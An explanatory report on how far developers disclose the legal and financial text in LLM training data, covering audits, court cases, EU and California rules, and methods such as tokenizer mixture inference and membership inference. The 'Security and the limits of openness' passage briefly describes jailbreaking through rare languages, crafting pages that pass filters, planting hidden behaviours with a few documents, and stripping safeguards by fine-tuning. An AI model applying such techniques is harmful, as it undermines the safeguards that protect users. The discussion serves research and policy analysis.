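Many developers describe their corpora with a phrase such as "web, books and code". Exact percentages help less than one might expect. In *What Carries Forward?*, an audit of such documentation, Islam and Zaman (2026) quote the mix Meta published for its first Llama model: 67% pages from Common Crawl, 15% from another web collection called C4, 4.5% each from GitHub, Wikipedia and books, 2.5% scientific papers, and 2% from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

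Web pages therefore made up 82% of the corpus, but the list doesn't show how many contained legal text. If 0.5% of the web text was legal, it would have made up 0.4% of the corpus, and if 4% was legal, it would have made up 3.3%. In a corpus of 32 trillion tokens, those shares would be about 130 billion tokens and about a trillion. Legal books and Stack Exchange questions about law would add an unknown amount to either figure.

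Counts by topic narrow the range of possible shares for legal and financial text. In DCLM, a large public collection of web pages, Chen and colleagues counted 170 billion tokens under "Crime and Law" and 310 billion under "Finance and Business". The collection has more than 3.8 trillion tokens even without its largest science and software topics, so the legal and financial topics make up at most about 4.4% and 8.1% of it. Academic PDFs added 43 billion tokens to the legal topic and 61 billion to the financial one.

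If the labels are right, these figures are upper limits on the amount of legal and financial text, because the categories are broad. "Crime and Law" presumably includes news about burglaries and advertisements for law firms, and "Finance and Business" covers far more than filings and earnings calls. But when Ettinger and colleagues tested the classifier they used for Olmo 3 on a sample of 20,000 pages, about a quarter of the pages it labelled "Crime and Law" belonged to other topics, and it missed about 28% of the pages that belonged in that category. The two errors nearly cancel out in that sample, so the total is more reliable than the label on any single page.

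Sampling changes the shares again before training. The mix chosen for Olmo 3 has a much larger share of pages about science and software than the original collection, so legal pages probably make up a smaller share. Ai2 publishes the original collection as *Dolma 3 Pool* and warns that Olmo 3 trained on a different selection, which it publishes separately. A count of company filings in the pool would include pages that Ai2 discarded, and would count a page only once even if Ai2 repeated it seven times.

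A catch-all category can also include court opinions that are not listed separately. DeepSeek's "other high-quality categories", for example, could include a collection like the one in the Pile.

### An audit of 41 releases

Islam and Zaman checked whether such gaps are common. They selected 41 model releases from 17 families and scored each on 24 yes-or-no criteria about pre-training. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 criteria on average, with a range from 1 to 10. The 14 fully open ones met 16.07, with a range from 14 to 18. These are the numbers that met the criteria closest to the questions above:

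| What the developer had to disclose | Open-weight releases (of 27) | Fully open releases (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 23 | 14 |
| How it acquired the data | 5 | 14 |
| The five largest public sources | 1 | 8 |
| All processing methods | 10 | 14 |
| Shares by language | 2 | 0 |
| Shares by subject or type of site | 0 | 3 |
| Enough detail to rebuild the data | 0 | 14 |
| Overlap with every capability test reported | 0 | 0 |

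None of the open-weight developers met the criterion for a breakdown by subject, the figure a lawyer or analyst would want most. Even a breakdown that met it might not show how much of the text was legal or financial, because the criterion requires only the main subjects or types of site, such as news or code.

The low scores don't always mean that a developer disclosed nothing. Meta checked Llama 3.1's training data for overlap with important benchmarks and published results, but got no credit because it didn't cover every test. Olmo 3 got no credit for languages, although its web pages and PDFs are meant to be entirely in English. All 41 releases, including the 14 fully open ones, failed a criterion on whether an outside party has direct access to the data. It requires the developer to name such a party, which makes little sense when anyone can download the corpus.

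Part of the difference between the two groups follows from how Islam and Zaman defined them. They counted a release as fully open if the developer provided its training code and its data, or enough information to rebuild them, and two of the 24 criteria give points for the same things. Four other criteria concern licensed data and user data, and a developer can earn these points by stating that it used none. Without these six criteria, the gap is smaller, but fully open releases still average 10.2 out of 18, compared with 5.0 for open-weight ones.

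GPT-5.6, an AI model, extracted the audit's evidence and proposed the scores. Both researchers checked every score, but the second could see the first's decisions, so the audit doesn't measure how often two people scoring independently would agree. A release with several models got credit if the developer had disclosed the information for any of them. The sample leaves out Kimi and GLM, two of the strongest open-weight families on legal benchmarks, and its newest Qwen model is Qwen 3. The audit is good evidence that disclosure is often poor, but it doesn't cover Kimi K3, so a buyer of that model still has to read its own report.

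The audit also addresses the last item on the list, whether earlier statements still apply. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases in ten families. Scores fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. They counted information from an older report towards a new release's score only if the developer stated that it still applied, so some scores may have fallen because developers did not confirm practices that had stayed the same.

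A total score can also rise while a developer discloses less about some things. Llama 3.1 scored higher than Llama 2 (8 against 6) because Meta described its data processing in more detail, but Meta no longer gave a qualifying breakdown by language. Meta also never restored the list of named sources it had published for the first Llama, so a reader who used that list to estimate how much legal text Llama 3.1 had trained on would be guessing.

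DeepSeek's score fell from 6 for its early models to 5 for V3, 4 for V3.2 and 3 for V4-Flash, which got credit only for data size, training stages and training objectives. DeepSeek refers readers of the V4 report to its methods for V3, but Islam and Zaman gave V3 no credit on any of the three processing criteria. The model card has "N/A" in the row for models that V4 depends on, which could mean that there are none or that DeepSeek didn't answer. The audit gave no credit for this entry.

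### Other measures of disclosure

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, have shifted toward models with undisclosed training data. Models whose developers had disclosed their training data and made it available fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and earlier to 39.8% in 2025, while models with undisclosed data rose from 9.8% to 43.1%.

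These figures cover 2,875 of the most popular models, including image and speech models, which together account for about half of all downloads. Models that generate text made up only about a fifth of downloads in 2025. Small text-labelling models such as BERT dominated the earlier period, so some of the decline reflects a change in what people download. Developers didn't necessarily become more secretive about the same kinds of model.

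All 14 fully open releases in the audit met a requirement similar to the Open Source Initiative's, which none of the 16 releases that Mozilla examined had met. Mozilla therefore probably examined mostly better-known commercial models. Whether releases meet such a requirement affects many users, since eight of the ten models that processed the most text in August 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, had open weights.

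The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from which Islam and Zaman took their criteria, scores companies on 100 indicators that also cover safety, use and social effects. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. They found that companies were especially secretive about training data, and that none adequately disclosed the overlap between that data and tests.

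The fall in the average overstates the decline in transparency, because the team made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time. According to Stanford CRFM's summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the newcomers were DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26) and two companies that scored 14 each. The other nine companies averaged about 49, so the newcomers lowered the 2025 average by more than eight points. But seven of those nine also scored lower than the year before, including Meta, which fell by 29 points, and Mistral, which fell by 37.

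IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, and released its model's weights. A commercial developer can therefore disclose far more than DeepSeek or Alibaba does.

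## Why training data are withheld and what the law requires

IBM's record makes it hard for other developers to argue that they can't disclose their training data. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), IBM was the only one of thirteen companies to describe its data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them, and the only one to give outside parties such as auditors access. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on each company's priorities. Customers seem to matter too. Stanford CRFM found that the four companies that sell to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they built their models, perhaps because business customers ask for that information.

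xAI, the maker of Grok, has given its reasons for secrecy in court. For DeepSeek, Moonshot and most other open-weight developers, outsiders have to infer the motives from the risks these companies face.

### Copyright in headnotes and books

Publishing a corpus makes copyright claims easier to bring. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, point out that anyone can search an open corpus for protected works, whereas it is harder to prove what a closed one contained. They report that legal uncertainty has already led developers to release less training data.

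Training records can become evidence in a legal dispute. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes how Ross Intelligence, a start-up, trained a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from about ten million judgments. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for the training, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The drafters based many of the questions on headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. A headnote is an editor's short summary of one point of law in a judgment.

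Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. The trial judge compared the memo questions with the headnotes and the judgments, and ruled that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. On 29 September 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld this ruling. The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that copying them was not fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. An important reason was that Ross had used them to build a direct competitor to Westlaw.

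The case isn't over. Thomson Reuters claims infringement of 21,787 headnotes, and the ABA Journal quotes the trial judge as ruling that the rest must go to trial. Ross, which closed its service in 2021, asked in October for time until 3 November to seek a rehearing, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that Ross has since urged the full court to reconsider the decision.

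Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) calls the case the first copyright dispute over AI training to reach a US appeals court, but notes that Ross's system, which only returned existing passages, wasn't generative. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that companies with generative models should still be concerned. They have some reason to be, since a chatbot that answers legal questions may also compete with Westlaw.

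Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. There are few ways to write "the limit for breach of a written contract in California is four years", but the court found a "creative spark" in the headnotes.

Both sides agreed that the judgments themselves were free to use. The case therefore gives developers a reason to hide their use of headnotes, and perhaps of textbooks or market news, but not how many American judgments they used.

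Anthropic agreed to pay a much larger sum, $1.5 billion, to settle with authors who sued it for downloading their books from two pirate libraries. The judge had earlier ruled that AI companies could train on books they had bought legally but not on pirated ones, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), filed on 20 July, covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each, before costs and fees. The authors gave up claims over Anthropic's past copying of those works, but not claims about the model's outputs or about anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

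By early September, Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) had reported three appeals. Two came from lawyers who wanted a share of the fees. The third came from an author who objected to the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books. That appeal could delay payment. A hundred authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement have sued separately.

At $3,000 a work, a developer that had used 10,000 pirated law textbooks might owe $30 million, so it would have a strong reason not to publish a list. But secrecy didn't protect Anthropic for long, because the authors' lawyers used discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, to learn what it had downloaded. The settlement gives a developer that bought or licensed its books much less reason to hide them. Meta stopped naming its sources after the first Llama, which fear of lawsuits or fear of competitors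 would explain equally well.

### Trade secrets

xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law that requires developers to summarise their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". In a later motion, described in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), xAI added that developers spend a lot of time and money finding good data.

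The experiments on data selection support part of this argument, because the choice of web pages greatly affected how many facts a model could recall. A competitor would gain a lot from knowing how to choose the best pages, but much less from knowing that 2% of a corpus was legal text, because the hard work is in finding, filtering and combining the documents.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the California law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming other people's work as its secret, because the material includes personal data and copyrighted works that xAI obtained from others. The complaint about ownership is fair, but a selection of public documents can still be commercially valuable if nobody else knows how to make it.

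Ai2's openness is weak evidence that disclosure is harmless, because Ai2 is a non-profit and doesn't depend on selling its models. IBM's openness is better evidence, though IBM may lose less from disclosure than a company that depends on having the strongest model.

### Licences and personal data

A licence to train on documents doesn't necessarily include a right to publish them. Zingg and colleagues report that Nvidia withholds part of the training data for Nemotron 3 because it lacks redistribution rights. They expect most owners of proprietary data to refuse permission to publish it, so a developer that insists on publishing everything may have to train on worse data. This could matter a lot in law and finance, where publishers charge for legal commentary and market news.

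Privacy is another reason to withhold training data. Judgments name litigants, witnesses and sometimes children, and a downloadable corpus would make these names much easier to search. Software for removing personal data makes mistakes. Withholding the corpus protects privacy only partly, because researchers have extracted training text even from closed models.

Neither problem prevents a developer from publishing a total. DeepSeek could state how many tokens of its licensed data were legal text without releasing any of that text. A supplier might have insisted on confidentiality, but that is only a guess.

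### Security and the limits of openness

Zingg and colleagues also argue that publishing a corpus can help attackers. People can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language that was rare in its training data, and an open corpus shows which languages are rare. Someone who knows how a developer filters web pages can write harmful pages that pass the filter. If the developer publishes links instead of text, an attacker may be able to change the linked pages.

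They also argue that openness gives users less assurance with large language models than with ordinary software. A programmer can often rebuild an open-source program from its code and check that the result matches the published version exactly. Almost nobody can afford to retrain a large language model, and even the same code and data would produce slightly different parameters. A law firm that downloads Olmo 3 therefore has to trust that Ai2 used the corpus it published. A malicious developer could plant a hidden behaviour with only a few documents, which users would struggle to find among billions. Even if users discovered the behaviour, they would have no cheap and reliable way to remove it.

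This is a convincing argument that an open corpus doesn't prove a model is safe, but it gives an open-weight developer little reason to withhold its data. Many of the attacks the paper describes work best with the weights, and anyone who has them can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. DeepSeek and Moonshot accepted that risk when they released their models. Publishing the data as well seems to add less danger than releasing the weights, since an attacker can find a poorly protected language by trying several. Publishing the total amount of legal text in the training data would not help with any of these attacks.

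An open corpus can be useful even when nobody can verify it completely. Zingg and colleagues accept that it lets users search for benchmark questions and helps regulators and researchers audit a model. A buyer who finds LegalBench questions in the corpus has reason to doubt the model's LegalBench score, whether or not a hidden attack exists elsewhere. Zingg and colleagues don't recommend one level of openness for everybody, and suggest that open weights and code with closed data may suit some users.

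The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the disclosure law that xAI is challenging, even though xAI says the law violates the company's right to free speech. Its brief in the lawsuit, Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues more broadly that large companies control information about how their systems work and that transparency laws help people make informed choices.

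### Records that developers don't have

Some developers may be unable to list everything they used. California is considering another bill, AB 412, that would require developers to identify the copyrighted works in their training data. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects in Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) that the bill would require "information that often does not exist".

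The Anthropic settlement suggests that Mullin has a point. It covers only books with registered copyrights, which are relatively easy to trace because they have identification numbers and registration records that most web pages lack. Even so, the administrator needed help from authors' groups, more than 170 publishers and commercial databases to find the owners.

A developer can use a subject classifier to estimate how much of a corpus is legal text, and publish the classifier's error rate with the estimate. This is far easier than finding the owner of every page. Missing records therefore reasonably excuse an incomplete list of works, but not the lack of an estimate by subject.

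Synthetic text is harder to trace because, when another company's model wrote it, the developer usually can't tell which documents that model had learned from. Zingg and colleagues warn that even fully open models can be trained on such text. A company that starts from someone else's weights has the same problem. Harvey built Tenet on Kimi K3 and presumably has no copy of Moonshot's corpus, so it probably couldn't tell a client how much legal text the model was pre-trained on. Developers can still disclose which model they used and how much of the text it wrote.

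### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. Releasing a model under an open-source licence can exempt the provider from some of the Act's other documentation duties, but not from this one.

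Providers must use a template that the European Commission adopted in July 2025. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes it as a "common minimal baseline". According to ISMS.online's *What is the Content Training Summary Template?*, the Commission designed it to protect trade secrets as well as to inform the public. The template is much less detailed than a report like Olmo 3's.

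The provider reports the amount of text by ticking one of three ranges: under a billion tokens, from a billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. It names the main public datasets and describes the types of content in general terms. If it crawled the web itself, it lists the sites that supplied the most text. It must disclose whether it licensed data from rights holders but doesn't have to name them.

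Enforcement began a year after the duty took effect. AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026* explains that the Commission can now request documents, evaluate models and ask providers to take corrective steps. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A buyer may therefore find no summary for an older model even if its developer is following the law.

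### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians, and has no exemption for open-weight models. Its main requirement is a "high-level summary" of the training datasets that covers twelve topics, according to a court's description quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).

California's AI training data transparency law requires a developer to summarize its training data, including where the data came from, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). The developer must also report how many data points the datasets contain, but can give a general range. The law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works,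 according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). An author might learn from a summary which dataset to check, but not whether it includes a particular book.

xAI has so far failed to stop the law. In March 2026 a federal judge found that the company had not yet shown it was likely to win, as reported in Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI found no decision by 28 November. Lawfare expects the outcome to affect other AI transparency laws, because it may determine how strictly courts examine them under the constitutional protection of free speech.

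CAIDP reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already working to comply. OpenAI has also released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, which was used in the Japanese finance experiment.

### Whether a summary would show how much law a model learned from

Suppose two developers each train a model on 20 trillion tokens. One uses 200 billion tokens of legal text (1%) and the other uses 2 trillion (10%). On the EU template, both would tick "over 10 trillion". Both might name Common Crawl as a source and list legal documents among the types of content. Their summaries could look the same even though one model had trained on ten times as much legal text.

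The summary California requires wouldn't necessarily distinguish them either, because both developers could truthfully name the same sources and give the same range for the number of data points. Even a more exact total, like the one DeepSeek publishes for V4, wouldn't help.

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI is more demanding, but it is voluntary. It requires developers to disclose enough information for someone else to build an equivalent system. That person would need to know roughly how much text came from each source, so a developer that used a separate archive of court judgments could hardly leave out its size. Zingg and colleagues still consider the definition too loose, because developers can meet it without releasing the data.

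| | EU summary | California AB 2013 | Open Source AI Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers comply? | Yes, for general-purpose models on the EU market | Yes, for generative AI available to Californians | No |
| Total amount of text | One of three ranges | A general range is enough | Enough detail to build an equivalent system |
| Sources | Main public datasets and most-used crawled sites | Sources or owners of datasets | Full description of the data |
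| Share of legal or financial text | Not required | Not required | Often possible to estimate |

Even the definition doesn't guarantee an answer. Outsiders can rebuild Olmo 3's corpus but would still have to classify its web pages to find the legal and financial text.

The required summaries can still show that certain documents were present. If a developer crawled the web itself and listed the SEC's website among its largest sources, an analyst could infer that the model probably trained on company filings. If the site were missing from the list, the analyst would learn less, because the same filings could have come from a public dataset or a licensed collection.

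A fund may find these summaries more useful than a law firm would, because both the EU and California ask developers when they collected the data. If the latest date is accurate, the fund knows when a back-test can safely start, but a law firm still wouldn't know how well the model learned the statutes passed before that date.

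## Inferring the training text from a released model

A developer that releases a model's weights usually also releases its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Both are trained on text the developer chose, so someone who downloads Kimi K3 can look for traces of that text even if Moonshot never describes it. The methods range from a calculation on the tokenizer that takes at most a day to tests that require training more than a hundred other models.

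### The order of a tokenizer's merges

Most tokenizers learn their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. The software breaks sample text into single bytes, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often and merges it into a new token. It repeats the count and the merge tens of thousands of times. The finished tokenizer includes the full list of merges in the order they were made.

Suppose the sample text was part court opinions and part web pages, and at one step the leading candidates were "plain" + "tiff" and "down" + "load". Per million words, the first pair occurs 900 times in opinions and 10 times on web pages, and the second occurs 20 times in opinions and 300 times on web pages. (These counts are invented.) If the tokenizer merged "plaintiff" first, that pair must have been at least as common in the mixture. With a share $\alpha$ of opinions, this means:

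$$900\alpha + 10(1-\alpha) \ge 20\alpha + 300(1-\alpha)$$

Opinions therefore made up at least 25% of the text. If "download" had come first, they would have made up at most 25%. Each merge was chosen over many other candidates, so the list gives a huge number of such limits.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, turned this into a method that needs only the merge list and sample text from each category. Their software applies the merges to the samples one at a time, counts the pairs at each step and finds the category shares that best fit the merge order. They tested it on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. With five kinds of source (web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code), the estimated shares were typically off by a little over one percentage point, compared with about 20 for random guesses. With five languages, the typical error was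 well under a tenth of a point.

The categories did not include law or finance. An investigator could add a sample of court opinions, but legal English would be hard to distinguish because it shares most of its vocabulary with other English. Distinctive phrases such as "written notice" wouldn't help, because tokenizer merges never cross from one word to the next and so the phrase can't become a token. Even an error of one percentage point would be serious if legal text made up only 1% or 2% of a general corpus.

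A tokenizer's training text can also differ from the model's, so a mixture inferred from the tokenizer may not describe the model's data. Hayase and colleagues estimate that the first Llama tokenizer was trained on 23.1% books and 11.3% web pages, whereas Meta reported 4.5% books and 82% web pages for the model itself. They suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on different text. Some developers reuse an existing tokenizer instead of training their own. Llama 3's tokenizer copies its first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's, so those merges reflect OpenAI's text rather than Meta's.

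Newer methods test whether a tokenizer was trained on a particular dataset. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training some tokenizers with the dataset and some without it, then checking whether the released tokenizer contains the unusual tokens that appear only in the first group. Analysts had earlier found tokens unique to the forum Reddit in OpenAI's tokenizer. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) reports that such rare tokens still reveal datasets after several defences, including deleting the most distinctive tokens. An odd token found only on one legal publisher's website would therefore be a useful clue, though again only about the tokenizer's training text.

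### Low loss on court opinions

The next easiest check is to calculate the model's loss on a sample of court opinions. This requires the weights, or a service that reports token probabilities. A low loss does not prove that those opinions were in the training corpus.

It is especially hard to infer whether a model was trained on a particular court opinion, because opinions repeat each other so much. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) compared text held out of the Pile, an open corpus that includes US court opinions, with the text used for training. On average, 62.3% of the seven-word sequences in the held-out court opinions also appeared in the training text, compared with 41.0% for biomedical papers. A model can predict much of a new opinion well because it has learned from older ones that quote the same statutes and use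 the same stock phrases.

A recent experiment separates the effect of training on a document from the effect of training on similar ones. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data. They then repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small fully open model, with those documents included. They could compare the result with a model Ai2 had already released, which was trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions.

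Adding one copy of an academic paper to the training data lowered the model's loss on that paper by 0.023 more than on a matching paper that was left out. But loss also fell by 0.042 on papers from the same source that were never added. All the added documents together made up only 0.135% of the training tokens.

Low loss on court opinions is therefore better evidence about the kind of text in a corpus than about any one document. A strong model has low loss on almost everything, so an investigator would need to compare models. They could measure several models' loss on court opinions and on news articles, in bits per byte, and look for one whose loss on opinions is unusually low given its loss on news. That model probably trained on more legal text, but estimating the percentage would require similar models whose share of legal text is known.

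### Testing a single document

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular document was in the training data. The tester calculates a score for the document and classifies it as seen if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the loss. A better one subtracts the loss of a second model, called a reference model, to allow for some documents being easier to predict than others:

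$$f(x) = L(x) - L_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

A strongly negative value means that the model predicts the document much better than the reference model does. Other scores compare the model's loss on the document with how much ordinary software can compress the text, or with the loss on slightly altered copies. Another uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability.

Researchers usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a test rates a randomly chosen training document as more likely to have been in the training data than a randomly chosen unseen document. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Duan and colleagues tried five scoring methods on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, which were trained on the Pile. Computer code was the only one of the seven kinds of text on which any method reached an AUC of 0.6.

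They give two main reasons. A large model usually trains on each document about once among billions of others, so one document changes it very little. Documents inside and outside the training data also share many passages, which blurs the distinction between them. If a lease is 95% standard clauses that appear on a thousand websites, a model has effectively trained on most of it even if that lease was not in the corpus. The tests also handle near-copies badly. When Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in training documents with words of similar meaning, the tests flagged the altered documents as training data less often than documents the model had never trained on.

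Earlier papers had reported much better results, mostly because their seen documents were older than their unseen ones. Duan and colleagues reproduced the effect with Wikipedia articles. When the seen and unseen articles came from the same period, the best test on the largest model had an AUC of 0.58. When the unseen articles were from August 2023 or later, more than three years newer than the seen ones, the AUC rose to 0.80. New articles mention new people and events, which are harder for a model to predict.

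Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, showed this even more directly. They took a benchmark that counts older Wikipedia text as seen and newer text as unseen, and replaced all the "seen" text with old text that Pythia had never trained on. A leading test still had an AUC of 0.7, although Pythia had seen none of the text. Comparing court judgments from 2019 with those from 2026 would have the same problem, because the newer ones cite statutes that didn't exist in 2019.

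### Stronger tests with reference models

Weak results might only reflect weak tests. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, checked this with one of the strongest known methods. For each test, they trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of a pool of web documents. About half of the models had therefore trained on any given document, so the team could estimate the loss to expect with and without training on it, and compare the target model's loss with both estimates.

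The test's best AUC under ordinary training conditions was 0.699. On the largest model, with about a billion parameters, its AUC was 0.553. The test worked better when a model trained on the same documents repeatedly. For a 140-million-parameter model, AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Most outsiders couldn't achieve even these results, because they can't train 128 copies of a commercial model or sample from its private corpus.

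Banaei and colleagues used an even better reference, a model that differed only in the inserted documents, and reached an AUC of 0.767. But when they set the threshold to wrongly flag only 1% of unseen documents, the test caught just 3.8% of the seen ones. Adjusting the score for each token and setting a separate threshold for each source raised this to 31.4%. Suppose a firm uses the basic version on 10,000 contracts, 100 of which were in the training data. The test would correctly flag about four contracts and wrongly flag 99, so about 96% of its positive results would be wrong.

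Repeated text is much easier to detect. The test caught most of the inserted academic papers once they had appeared between four and eight times. A famous judgment copied across many websites should therefore be easier to detect than an ordinary lease. The evidence also largely survives post-training, with 89% of the average effect remaining after Ai2's full procedure.

*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model reconstruct candidate text, and reports consistent improvements over tests that only measure the model's existing responses. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuned models are much more vulnerable to membership inference than pre-trained ones. A firm that fine-tunes a model on client contracts and shares the weights therefore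 takes a bigger privacy risk than these pre-training results suggest.

### One contract and a thousand contracts

A test that is nearly useless on one document can be very reliable on a collection. Suppose a test is right 60% of the time on both seen and unseen contracts, which is more accurate than most of the simple tests were. If a contract is equally likely to be seen or unseen, a positive result raises the probability that it was seen from 50% to 60%. If only one contract in ten was in the corpus, a positive result raises the probability from 10% to just 14%.

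Applied to 1,000 contracts, the test should flag about 600 if the model saw all of them and 400 if it saw none. If those are the only two possibilities and the results are independent, chance typically moves either count by only about 15, so a tester who uses 500 as the cutoff will be wrong about once in ten billion times.

This certainty depends on the assumptions:

| Situation | Expected positive results out of 1,000 |
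|---|---|
| Model saw none of the contracts | 400 |
| Model saw 10% of them | 420 |
| Model saw none, but the false-alarm rate for such contracts is 45% | 450 |
| Model saw all of them | 600 |

The second row is hard to distinguish from the first, so the test could fail to detect that a developer used part of the collection. The third row could lead to a more serious error. If the tester measured the 40% false-alarm rate on documents less formulaic than the contracts, 450 positive results would look like good evidence that the model had seen a quarter of the contracts, when it had seen none.

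Independence between results matters just as much, because contracts written from the same few templates tend to get the same result, right or wrong. If the correlation between any two results is only 0.05, the 1,000 contracts provide about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the tester would be wrong nearly one time in five.

### Testing a collection

Maini and colleagues developed this idea into dataset inference, which replaces the assumed false-alarm rate with a real comparison. It has four steps:

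1. The tester gathers documents that the developer may have used and similar ones that it couldn't have had.
2. The tester calculates 52 membership scores for every document.
3. Using part of each group, a simple statistical model learns which combination of scores best separates the two groups.
4. The tester applies that combination to the remaining documents and checks whether the average difference is too large to be chance.

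The output is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the developer hadn't used the documents. With 1,000 documents from each group, the p-value for a Pythia model was below 0.1 for all 20 parts of the Pile tested, and often far lower. For more than half of the parts, about 100 documents were enough. The method raised no false alarm when the model had trained on neither group, although those checks used half as many documents and so were less likely to find a spurious difference.

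Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, also conclude that membership tests work on large language models only when testers pool many documents. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection when they had a nearly perfect reference model, but 87 when they used the published model from just before the final training stage.

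The hardest requirement to meet is a group of similar documents that the model has not seen. Maini and colleagues suggest that an author could use unpublished drafts, and a legal publisher could do the same with unpublished commentary. But drafts are usually less polished, and may be harder for a model to predict for that reason alone. A fair comparison is even harder to find for public judgments, because a developer could have collected nearly all of those from a given period. If the two groups are not comparable, a low p-value shows only that they differ, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the developer trained on one of them.

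*Uncovering the Tells* (2026) describes a newer method that needs the model's output but not its token probabilities. Tested on eleven base models, it identified 116 of 129 collections they had trained on and flagged 9 of 179 they hadn't. With about the same rate of false alarms, plain loss identified only 21. Six of the nine false alarms were for patents from 2025. Contracts and court opinions, like patents, are full of standard phrases, so they might also cause more false alarms than the overall rate suggests. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) likewise names distribution shift (differences between the two groups of text) as a reason such methods fail.

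### Passages a model can reproduce

The strongest evidence about a single document comes from the model reproducing a long passage of it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured this for 200 books and 14 models. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

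$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The team then moved ten characters forward and repeated the calculation until they reached the end of the book. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability of the whole continuation was at least 0.1%. This requires the model to give nearly every correct token a very high probability, because even 90% for each token gives the whole continuation a probability of only 0.5%.

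The absence of memorised passages is very weak evidence that a document wasn't in a model's training data. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, but most models hadn't memorised most books. The novel *Sandman Slim* was also in Llama 3.1 70B's training data, yet the passages the model had at least a 1% chance of reproducing covered only 0.38% of the text. Hayes and colleagues used a strong membership test to pick the 1,000 documents most likely to be in the training data. Of these, 713 were in it, but even the easiest of the 713 to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

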